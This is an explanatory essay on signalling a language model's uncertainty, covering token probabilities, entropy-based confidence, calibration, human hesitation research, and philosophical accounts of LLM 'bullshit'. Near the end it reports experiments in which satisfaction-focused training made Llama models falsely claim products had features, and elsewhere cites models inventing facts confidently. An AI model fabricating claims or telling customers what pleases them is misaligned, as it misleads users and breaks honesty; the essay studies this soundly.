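# Signalling a language model's uncertainty during generation: can it be done, and would it reduce bullshitting?

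## What a low-confidence marker is

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it produces fluent text whether or not it has any basis for it. Suppose someone asks a model when an obscure road bridge opened, and it answers "It opened in 1961." It would word the answer the same way for a famous bridge, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the date is a guess. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) see model errors as so troublesome because models phrase false statements as confidently as true ones, whereas people have at least a rough sense of how sure they are and can word their claims to match.

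A low-confidence marker is anything added to a model's text, or displayed with it, that shows the reader that a passage is low in confidence. It might be the word "possibly", a colour behind a date, or a percentage. A marker must be based on a signal, which is a measurable quantity in the model or its output. Markers might help against fabrication (a specific claim, such as a name, date or citation, produced without knowledge to support it) and against bullshitting, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described as speaking without regard to whether what one says is true. For this to work, it must be possible to read the signal reliably, and seeing the marker must also improve people's judgement.

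### How "1961" gets into the sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the production of a single token with small numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token of the text so far by a list of numbers, the token's hidden state. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the hidden state at the last position comes to reflect the whole text up to that point. The model then compares this last list, *h*, with a learned list *w*ᵢ for each token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each candidate gets a raw score:

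*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is a learned constant. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If four candidate tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the temperature setting *T* is 1, their probabilities, called the next-token distribution, are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The leading candidate's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2, although nothing inside the model has changed. So a probability means little unless one knows the temperature.

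A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. It may always take the most probable one or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

In the bridge example, with invented figures and each year treated as one token, the distribution after "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in" might put 0.97 on "1937". For the obscure bridge, it might put 0.12 on "1961", 0.11 on "1958", 0.09 on "1964" and spread the rest over dozens of other years. If the decoder draws "1961", the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, is 0.12. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard procedure then discards the distribution and passes on only the token. The next step therefore starts from text that does not mark "1961" as a guess.

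This is a convention and can be changed. Zhuang and colleagues built a variant that feeds the next step a blend of the chosen token and the distribution it came from, without retraining the model. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models and four tests of reasoning and coding. Hydari and Iqbal note that even in the standard procedure, most implementations cache what attention computed at earlier positions. That includes the position just before "1961", so a later step could in principle draw on some of the computation behind the guess. The reader still sees only the digits.

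### From the model's state to the reader's judgement

For a marker to do any good, four things have to happen in a row:

1. The model's state when it guesses differs from its state when it draws on something it learned.
2. Something reads the difference. This could be a formula applied to token probabilities, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property (here likely fabrication) from hidden states.
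3. The reading becomes visible in the text or beside it.
4. The reader acts on it, by checking the date, discounting it or leaving it out.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a wrong year for the bridge appears on many web pages and the model learned it from them. The model then assigns "1961" a high probability and gives it every time, and its internal state may be no different from when it gives a correct year. This is a confident error, a false claim for which the model's uncertainty signal is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call these errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will remove them.

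Or the state does differ, but the instrument picks up something else, such as the model's freedom to choose between two phrasings.

Alternatively, the model may have a signal of its uncertainty that its wording doesn't reflect. Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal this. If ten attempts give 1961 three times and conflicting years seven times, the model's intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, whether or not 1961 is correct. Yet the answer "It opened in 1961" conveys near certainty. Yona and colleagues measure how closely a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

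Even if all of that works, the reader may still copy the date into a leaflet without checking it, or may see so many warnings that they stop believing correct dates. Improving the signal won't fix either problem by itself.

### Forms and timing

The same doubt about the bridge can take quite different shapes on the page or in the ear.

| Form | The bridge answer with it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
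| Hedge | "I think it opened in 1961" | In the sentence, before or after the claim |
| Special token | A reserved symbol next to "1961", which the software may show as an icon | In the text, beside the doubtful word |
| Coloured span | "1961" on a yellow background | Laid over the text, as it appears or later |
| Score | "It opened in 1961. Confidence: 30%" | Usually after the answer |
| Spoken hesitation | "It opened in, um, 1961" | Just before the doubtful word |

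A hedge or a special token is part of the model's output, so every later token depends on it. A model that has written "I think" may continue differently from one that has not. Software outside the model adds colour, which does not affect what the model writes next. The simplest version highlights every low-probability token, an approach that Ahdritz and colleagues discuss and find inadequate. Scores can come from the model or from outside software. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a training method in which the model writes its own score. The prompt asks for an answer followed by a line such as "Confidence: 80%", and the number comes from a fixed set of tokens, for instance 0 to 100 or 0 to 9.

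A marker can cover just part of an answer. Yona and colleagues suggest flagging a single date or line of code in a long text, which disrupts reading much less than a general disclaimer.

When a marker can appear depends on when the signal exists. The model has computed hidden states for the whole question before it writes a word, so a reading taken there could put a warning in front of the answer or stop the answer altogether. A reading during the answer is possible too. *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes one at the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". It keeps the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes

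confidence = 1 − *H* / log 100, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*H* is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If one year has all the probability, the confidence is 1. If ten years share it equally, *H* is log 10 and the confidence is 0.5. Calculating the confidence requires only the ordinary generation of the answer. The measure suits a bare reply ("1961") better than a sentence such as "It opened in 1961", because the word "It" is not in doubt.

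A confidence measurement taken after the answer can use more information. For comparison, *The First Token Knows* also samples ten more completions and checks how many agree with the original answer. Each marker then requires ten extra generations, and the reader may have read past the sentence by the time the marker appears.

### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways for a confidence signal to be good, and a signal can have either without the other.

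Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. A model that attaches 80% to a hundred dates is calibrated at that level if eighty of them are right. Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give an example of calibration without discrimination. If a model attaches a score of 0.6 to every answer and 60% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But someone who gets a hundred bridge dates from it can tell only that about forty are wrong, not which ones.

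Conversely, confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be too high overall. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 and a right one with 0.99. The right answer ranks above the wrong one, but the average confidence is about 0.95 when only half the answers are correct.

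Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gives five bridge dates. Three are right, with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8. The wrong date has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right date (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal scores 1.0. Ties count as half, so the constant score of 0.6 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the level of chance.

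AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking because one can use a set of checked answers to rescale the scores until the percentages match the actual results. If the signal rates a correct date as more uncertain than a wrong one, rescaling won't reverse that order.

In practice, a score can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests twelve models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. A score based on the probability of the chosen answer's label was among the best at separating right from wrong answers on eleven of the models, but among the worst calibrated on several. The paper recommends choosing a score for discrimination where a threshold decides whether the system answers at all, and for calibration where a clinician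 will see the number. Similar reasoning applies to markers. A yellow background needs a good ranking and a sensible cut-off, but not calibration, because it doesn't show a percentage. A printed "30%" needs both calibration and discrimination, because a score that always shows the same percentage can be calibrated but is of little use to the reader.

### Wording, question and fact

A flat next-token distribution shows that the model could have continued in several ways but not why, and the reason matters a good deal for a marker.

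Often a model spreads probability over several words only because the same thing could be worded in different ways. Ahdritz and colleagues contrast two sentences in which one word has a probability of 5%. In "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland", the low probability of "Finland" is a warning of a factual error, since the lake is in Sweden. In "Sweden has beautiful lakes", the low probability of "lakes" is harmless, because "landscapes", "cities" and "people" would also have fitted. Such harmless cases are common in text. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) finds that "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" are among the most frequent low-probability tokens in models' written reasoning, alongside words that do express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". Colouring every improbable token would therefore often highlight words like "Okay".

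A token can also have a low probability when several answers are equally right. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, it may give ten correct answers a probability of 0.1 each. Each probability is then low because the model has learned many correct answers.

The uncertainty may also be about what the question means. Two bridges may share a name, or a bridge's road deck may have opened years before its railway. The uncertainty signal tends to be too low in these cases. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a necessary detail removed. Averaged across the models, all sixteen measures worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of doubt,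 and worse when either of the other question types was included. When a question had several acceptable answers, uncertainty scores rose on correct replies. Scores on ambiguous questions were lower than on plain wrong answers, because the models almost never asked what the user meant and instead picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence.

The remaining kind of uncertainty is about the fact itself. There is one bridge, the question is clear, and the date exists, but the model has not learned it. Only this kind bears directly on fabrication. Choosing between "It opened" and "The bridge opened" involves no error, and giving the correct date of the wrong bridge is a misunderstanding, which the model can resolve by asking the user which bridge they mean. An invented year calls for a search, or at least a marker. Yona and colleagues argue on these grounds that a single number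 is not enough, since "It depends on which bridge you mean" and "I do not recall the date" call for different responses from the reader.

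## What human hesitation tells a listener

A person who can't quite remember when an obscure bridge opened may wait a few seconds, say "um" and then give the year with a rising pitch. Listeners tend to take these as signs of doubt. Psychologists have studied whether hesitation reflects what the speaker knows and what listeners conclude from it.

### The feeling of knowing

Much of this research starts from the feeling of knowing, the sense that you would recognise an answer you cannot currently recall. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) measured it in 106 people. Each person tried to answer general-information questions, picked the unanswered ones whose answers they thought they would be most likely to recognise, and then took a multiple-choice test. If the feeling is accurate, people should do better on the questions they picked.

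Such predictions are usually accurate, up to a point. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) list experiments on material ranging from nonsense syllables to capital cities and the names of entertainers, and describe the typical accuracy as intermediate.

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, proposes that the feeling reflects how much partial information about the missing answer comes to mind, and that it is only as valid as that information is accurate. Someone who has forgotten the bridge's opening year may still remember a ribbon being cut and a date in the sixties, and so feel close to the answer. If those fragments belong to a different bridge, the feeling may be just as strong but will mislead, so people, too, can make something like a confident error.

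### Answering trivia questions aloud

In 1993, Smith and Clark looked for traces of this feeling in speech. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) describes their experiment. Twenty-five students each answered 40 test questions in a one-to-one conversation. Every correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan and any delay probably came from retrieving the answer. One student, asked in which sport the Stanley Cup is awarded, waited 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey".

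Students who said "um" searched much longer for an answer than those who said "uh" or used no filler. They took 8.83 seconds on average from the end of the question to their final answer, compared with 2.65 seconds for "uh" and 2.23 for no filler. The pause after the filler averaged 4.12 seconds for "um" and 1.00 for "uh".

Clark and Fox Tree infer that the students could estimate how long retrieval would take before they had finished it. The students may instead have been responding to how long they had already searched. Subtracting the average pause after the filler from the average total time leaves about 4.7 seconds for "um" and 1.7 for "uh". If most of that time came before the filler, the students who said "um" had already been searching for longer, and a search that has been slow so far will often stay slow. Either way, the choice of filler carried information about how the search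 was going.

### What listeners make of it

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) first repeated the question-answering experiment. They asked people general knowledge questions, asked about their feeling of knowing for each, and checked whether they could recognise the answers. In a second experiment, listeners heard recordings of the spontaneous replies and judged whether the speaker knew the answer.

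Listeners rated a speaker's knowledge lower when an answer came after a longer delay or with a rising intonation, but higher when a non-answer such as "I don't know" came after a longer delay. This makes sense if listeners take a delay as a sign of searching. Someone who searches for five seconds and then says "1961" seems less sure than someone who says it at once. But someone who searches that long before giving up presumably had something to search for, and might well recognise the year on a list.

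The third experiment used recordings edited so that the delay was either one second or five. As before, the shorter delay raised ratings for answers and lowered them for non-answers. Filling the pause with "uh" or "um" strengthened the effect of hesitation, making answers sound less sure than after a silent pause and non-answers sound more like they came from someone who knew the answer.

Editing the recordings changed the delay without changing the speaker's memory, so the difference in ratings came from the sound alone. Listeners can pick up real information from hesitation, as Brennan and Williams conclude, but they also respond to hesitation that an experimenter has added.

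Listeners can also tell a filler from a mere interruption. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, a review by Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu (2023), covers an experiment by Barr and Seyfeddinipur in which people heard either "um" or a noise of the same length, such as a cough. After "um", they expected the speaker to mention something new. This expectation depended on what was new for that particular speaker, which suggests that listeners look for a reason why this person would be having difficulty now.

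Listeners don't always take hesitation to mean that the speaker lacks knowledge. In an example from Brennan and Williams, repeated by Dinkar and colleagues, someone asks to borrow a book and hears "um... all right". The owner knows whether the book is available, but the pause makes the borrower suspect that the owner is reluctant to lend it.

### Word or symptom?

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words that speakers use to announce a delay in speaking, "uh" for one they expect to be minor and "um" for one they expect to be major. Listeners infer any doubt from the announcement, by asking themselves why the speaker needs time. The same announcement can lead to different inferences. Clark and Fox Tree collect sixteen from earlier work and their own examples, including that the speaker is searching for a word, wants to keep the floor, wants to give it up, or is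 being polite.

The rival view is that fillers are a by-product of effort, like a grunt when lifting something heavy. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt wrote in 1989 that "uh" shows the speaker has just run into trouble but otherwise doesn't seem to mean anything.

Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence comes from the London–Lund corpus, 50 recorded British conversations containing about 170,000 words. Further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29%. Speakers put "um" before about 4% of short silences inside a phrase and 21% of long ones. For "uh", the share rose from about 4% to 10%. Speakers can apparently foresee a long delay to some extent, but roughly seven in ten of these long silences had no filler before them, so a listener who relied on "um" to predict them would miss most of them.

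In 2005, O'Connell and Kowal disputed the idea that "um" and "uh" signal a delay, based on six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. In most cases no silent pause followed either filler, so they concluded that neither could be such a signal. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes their analysis in a blog post, *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*. Another post on the same blog, *Fluent "disfluencies" again*, describes an "uh" that fits neither theory well. A general said it at a press briefing. It lasted 180 milliseconds and ran straight into the next word, so there was hardly any delay to announce and little sign of struggle.

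In a reply to their critics, *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree object that the filler is itself part of the delay. They also reanalysed the Clinton data and found an average silence of 340 milliseconds after "uh" and 420 after "um", a statistically significant difference. This doesn't answer O'Connell and Kowal's other complaint, that the two sets of durations overlap almost entirely. Even if the 80-millisecond difference between the averages is real, a listener can infer very little from any particular "um". When Brennan and Williams tested listeners, they found no support for a difference in meaning between the two fillers.

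The evidence on whether speakers control their fillers is stronger. Clark and Fox Tree draw together several experiments by other researchers:

- Lecturers at Columbia University produced 3.23 fillers a minute when lecturing and 5.18 when interviewed, although they paused more in the lectures.
- People who spoke in time to a metronome produced 2.06 fillers a minute, against 8.98 when they spoke freely at the same overall rate.
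- The drunker people became, the fewer fillers they used.

If hesitation were purely a symptom, it should increase with difficulty, and in these cases it didn't. An experiment reported in *Fillers as Signals* (2014) suggests that the audience also matters. People answering questions used many more fillers with a human partner than with a computer, and the mere presence of another person explained only a small part of the difference.

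Even so, a habit can depend on the audience without being a deliberate message. Corley and Stewart concluded in 2008 that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitation but that there is little evidence that speakers produce it intentionally. Clark and Fox Tree argue that experiments on listeners cannot show whether hesitation is intentional, because people can draw conclusions from a symptom just as well as from a word. They use evidence from pronunciation instead. Speakers often pronounce "the" plus "uh" as "thee-yuh", and to choose that first vowel they must have planned the "uh" before starting to say "the".

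Barr, in *Trouble in Mind*, takes a roughly middle position, comparing hesitations to hand gestures, which can reveal what is on a speaker's mind. Dinkar and colleagues find the evidence on production mixed, with some signs that speakers hesitate both strategically and unintentionally. That seems the fairest reading, because the planning and control experiments make it hard to argue that every "um" is involuntary but don't show that all of them are intended.

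The dispute matters for a low-confidence marker because the two accounts give a listener different reasons to trust a hesitation. If hesitation is a symptom, the search for an answer produces it, and it is hard to fake, like a blush. If "um" is a word, anyone can say it at any time, and it informs listeners only as long as speakers tend to say it when they are having difficulty. A written "um" is always the second kind, because typing it takes no struggle.

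### When a machine says "um"

Speech software can produce a hesitation without searching for what to say. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) recruited people in Ireland to play an online game with a speech agent. Player and agent took turns describing and selecting pictures of common objects on a grid, for 24 rounds after practice. The agent's descriptions were prerecorded in a synthetic voice. It spoke fluently to 30 of the players analysed and began with "uh, um" for 26. Everyone rated the agent before and after the game.

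The two groups initially gave the agent similar ratings for competence and dependability. By the end, these ratings had fallen significantly for the fluent agent (p < 0.001) but barely changed for the hesitant one (p = 0.83). Ratings of human-likeness and conversational flexibility showed no significant effect. Jacka and colleagues had also expected the hesitant agent to make players more attentive to what their partner could see, but those results were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

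Hesitation seems to have protected the agent's reputation, which does not necessarily contradict what Brennan and Williams found, because the questionnaires measured different things. Listeners in 1995 judged whether a speaker knew a particular answer, while the players in 2025 rated an agent's general ability as a partner. Someone can think a colleague is unsure of a date and still think well of the colleague. The result is weak evidence, since the groups were small and the players never learned whether they had picked the right picture. Still, the agent's "um" did not correspond to any difficulty, and people thought no worse of the agent for it and perhaps better. This raises the worry that a company could add hesitation to a voice product to make it more agreeable, and its users could not tell that from a sign of doubt.

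### Does the analogy hold for a language model?

In the trivia experiment, the delay came from retrieval, and harder searches took longer. A language model, however, passes every token through the same stack of layers, so "1961" for the obscure bridge takes about as much computation as "1937" for the Golden Gate. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, whether or not the model is uncertain. If words reach the screen in bursts, the cause may just as well be a busy server. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are a partial exception. They can use far more tokens on one question than on another, so the length of their reasoning is a possible signal of uncertainty.

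A better parallel is what happens just before the answer. The students who said "um" sensed some difficulty before they had an answer. A model also computes its next-token distribution before the decoder picks a year, so software could detect a flat distribution and insert an "um" where a person would hesitate.

Dinkar and colleagues describe work by Beattie and Butterworth, who found in 1979 that speakers hesitate before words that are improbable in their context, even when those words are as common in the language as more predictable ones. So people hesitate over wording as well as facts, and a listener who took every pause as doubt about a fact would make the same mistake as software that coloured every improbable word.

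Writing removes timing, so the reader of a letter cannot tell whether its author wrote the date at once or after a minute's pause. People who want to show hesitation in writing have to spell it out. Clark and Fox Tree observe that experienced users of email and chat type "uh" and "um" deliberately, with an intended meaning, so the typed "um" is a word whether or not the spoken one is.

Training text contains little spontaneous hesitation for a model to learn from. Dinkar and colleagues cite an estimate that disfluencies, which include repetitions and self-corrections as well as fillers, make up about 5 to 10% of natural conversation. Edited prose has hardly any. Even written records of speech often omit them. *Fluent "disfluencies" again* finds that the official transcript of the press briefing leaves out the filled pauses heard in the recording. Developers of speech recognition have also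 often treated disfluencies as something to detect and remove. Much of the hesitation that does reach written text is there for effect, as in a novelist's dialogue or a joke in a chat message, so a model that learns "um" from these sources learns when fictional characters and people making jokes use it.

Training on unedited transcripts would not solve this by itself. The "um" before "hockey" reflected a student's difficulty in remembering the sport. A model trained to predict that transcript would learn where people tend to hesitate, rather than where it is uncertain itself. There would be some overlap, since people and models are both likely to be unsure about an obscure bridge. But a model may have learned thousands of dates that would make any person pause, and may fail at something that people find easy.

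An "um" is therefore imitation if a model writes it because people do, or if a designer scripted it, as in the picture game. It carries information about the model only if it depends on a measurement of the model. A system might insert it whenever the entropy at the first token of a date passes some limit, or whenever a probe indicates likely fabrication. The word would then signal uncertainty as a yellow background does, and would be as reliable as the measurement behind it. It might suit a voice assistant better than colour would, because users have no screen to look at and already know how to interpret a pause.

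### How good is the human standard?

A language model's uncertainty marker shouldn't have to meet a standard that people don't meet. A person's feeling of knowing an answer predicts only moderately well whether they will recognize it. Hesitation reflects that feeling imperfectly, and the listener has to guess which of many possible reasons caused it.

Speakers also differ widely in how often they use fillers. Among 65 people in the London–Lund corpus who said more than a thousand words each, Clark and Fox Tree counted between 1.2 and 88.5 fillers per thousand words, with a median of 17.3. A listener can learn more from an "um" when the speaker rarely says it. Friends and colleagues can allow for this because they know how the person usually talks, but a stranger can't. An uncertainty marker driven by a measured signal could be easier to interpret than a human speaker's hesitation, since the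 developer can apply the same threshold to every answer and publish how often the flagged claims turned out to be wrong.

People also learn to hide their hesitation. Clark and Fox Tree point out that a filler shows listeners that the speaker is having trouble, which can undermine the authority of a broadcaster or a politician, and that courses in public speaking teach people to avoid fillers. The recorded inaugural addresses of American presidents from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um". Those speeches were prepared in advance, so their fluency doesn't show how much the presidents knew about what they were saying.

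## What bullshitting is and which part of it a marker could reach

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* is about speakers who don't care whether they get the facts right. A speaker who hides every hesitation may still care about that.

Frankfurt contrasts bullshitters with liars. Suppose a tour guide knows that a bridge opened in 1958 but tells a visitor it was 1961. This guide is lying, and has to keep the true date in mind to steer the visitor away from it. A second guide has no idea of the date and says 1961 because guides are supposed to have dates ready. The second guide is bullshitting, and would be even if the bridge had opened in 1961.

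Language Log's blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on what liars and bullshitters misrepresent. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what he believes about them. A bullshitter may misrepresent neither, but he does misrepresent his purpose. He seems to be passing on information when his real aim is, say, to sound competent.

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) lists four conditions that commentators have drawn from the essay. The bullshitter doesn't care whether the statement is true, doesn't care what the audience believes, intends to pass as someone who isn't bullshitting, and isn't lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that's true.

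Philosophers have since offered counterexamples to all four conditions, and some define bullshitting differently, for example as speaking without adequate evidence. A low-confidence marker could address that kind of bullshitting directly, since it is meant to show where the evidence is thin. Frankfurt's kind is harder to address because it is defined by the speaker's attitude.

### Bullshit even when true

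In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT. They argue that a language model predicts and picks its words without checking whether the result is true. In a popular version of the argument for Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that a chatbot is bullshitting even when its statements are true. On this view, the correct date for the Golden Gate and the invented one for the obscure bridge are equally bullshit, because the same process produced both.

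Hicks and colleagues call an utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if it is also meant to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit if it isn't.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT bullshits in the soft sense whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it trivially does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text, which will often be true, but only because true sentences are often likely ones.

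The argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. Developers shape a model to imitate a human conversational partner, and if this gives the model anything like an intention, the intention is to pass for one. Hicks and colleagues admit that this depends on disputed theories of mind. The intention can also come from a person, such as a student who hands in a generated essay and wants the teacher to think an attentive author wrote it.

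An obvious objection is that a rock doesn't care about truth either. Hicks and colleagues reply that a rock, unlike ChatGPT, doesn't produce text that looks like assertion. Fisher thinks this leaves a problem, because we don't normally count something as having said anything unless it had the right intentions. If wind in the trees sounds like "shhh", nobody has told us to be quiet. If a model has no mind, it isn't a speaker, so it is hard to see how it can be indifferent to the truth of what it says. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, another rebuttal, published in Times Higher Education, objects that Frankfurt's project was a moral one and that Hicks and colleagues misunderstand both the philosophy and the technology.

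Fisher solves this by dropping the mental vocabulary. She says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. Models can bullshit in this sense, but they need not if they have suitable safeguards. She gives the example of asking ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023, it described his misstep, the photographers and his good-natured smile. In November, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of any such incident. Fisher suspects that the system had begun to check its answers, but does not claim to know the cause. A single pair of replies is weak evidence of such a change, since a model that draws its tokens at random could produce both replies without any change to the system.

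Her definition is more useful for designing a marker because it counts only unassessed claims as bullshit, and a marker could single those out. If everything a model writes were bullshit, the marker would have to cover both "1937" and "1961", which wouldn't help the reader choose between them.

### Guessing or confabulating?

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a different account in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). At school, he guessed on multiple-choice questions because wrong answers weren't penalized. For the same reason, he could have written "John Smith" whenever a history test asked for a name he didn't know, and might have gained a point over his whole school career. He was too embarrassed to do it. Models have no embarrassment, and they learn by predicting trillions of tokens, where even a wild guess is occasionally rewarded. They keep guessing when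 people use them, except where post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) has made them guess less.

Alexander thinks the model knows its guess is very probably wrong. His evidence is that researchers who look inside a model during a fabrication see activity in features related to deception. He had planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it because the model is giving its best guess and has no better answer to hide.

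The post doesn't describe the experiments behind this claim, and "deception" is the researchers' label for a pattern of activity that may have other causes, such as inventing a story. At most, this kind of evidence shows that a model's state differs when it fabricates, which doesn't settle whether the model "knows" it is fabricating.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes that point while arguing for the word "confabulation" instead. The memory researchers Gilboa and Moscovitch described confabulation in 2015 as "honest lying", in which patients give plainly false information without knowing it is false. The commenter cites two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which brain activity differed between true and false memories even when people endorsed both. So a person's brain can contain a difference that the person has no access to, and the same may be true of a model. Alexander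 replied that he had considered a comparison with this kind of memory disorder but did not see how training would encourage it.

These accounts make different predictions about the signal a marker would need.

| Account | Does the model's state differ when it fabricates? | Could the model report the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Bullshit (Hicks and colleagues) | There is little reason to expect a difference connected with truth | No |
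| Shameless guess (Alexander) | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded it |
| Confabulation (the reader) | Often, perhaps by degrees | Not reliably, although an outside instrument might detect it |

The first row depends on a claim that goes beyond indifference to the truth. In Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues see little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. If probes can separate fabrications from remembered facts, that claim is wrong, but the chatbot could still be indifferent to the truth, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth and not use it.

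Guessing and confabulation differ in how the model responds when someone asks about its answer. A guesser should be able to admit that it guessed when there is no penalty for doing so, while a confabulator would vouch for the answer even as a probe flagged it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reports an exchange that looks like guessing. A user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it agreed and apologised. But an apology is also the most likely text to follow a challenge, so the exchange doesn't show that the model had any doubt when it gave the time.

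None of these accounts predicts a signal for a confident error, since a model that has learned a wrong date isn't guessing or filling a gap in its memory.

### A number for indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn Frankfurt's contrast into a measurement. They compare what a model "believes" with what it claims. For the belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether a product has a certain feature, and take the probability *p* that it gives to "yes" at the first token of its reply. For the claim *y*, another language model reads the assistant's answer to a customer and records 1 if the answer presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The Bullshit Index is

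BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *μ*₁ is the average belief in the statements the assistant claimed were true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it claimed were false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claimed were true. *r* is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose a shop assistant model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 that four televisions can show high dynamic range (HDR) pictures. It tells the customer that the first three can and the fourth can't. Then *μ*₁ = 0.633, *μ*₀ = 0.1, *σ* = 0.316 and *q* = 0.75, which gives *r* = 0.73 and a Bullshit Index of 0.27. Other patterns of claims show what the index measures:

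- If it claims HDR for only the first two, *r* is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. Its claims follow its beliefs closely.
- If it claims HDR for only the last two, *r* is −0.95 and the index is again 0.05. This is systematic lying, which also depends on the beliefs.
- If it claims HDR for the first and the last, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. Its claims have no correlation with its beliefs.

An assistant that faithfully reports mistaken beliefs also gets a low score. The index therefore separates honest mistakes from bullshit, but a low score doesn't guarantee accuracy.

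The index has no value if the assistant claims HDR for every television, because there is then no *μ*₀. Yet a seller who does this is about as indifferent to the truth as a seller can be. The formula also records each claim only as true or false, with no separate value for "I'm not sure". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

### What happens when training rewards satisfaction

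The main experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that would earn high ratings. DeVilling argues that RLHF makes a model structurally indifferent to truth, because raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalise admissions of ignorance. Liang and colleagues tested a similar claim on two small models, Llama-2-7b (2023) and Llama-3-8b (2024), before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction.

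The experimenters used the Marketplace dataset, 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks about a particular feature. They varied the assistant's private information about the cheapest product so that the feature was present, absent or unspecified, giving 3,600 scenarios in total.

When the feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. Its correct admissions that the information was missing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the model had information that the feature was absent, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way.

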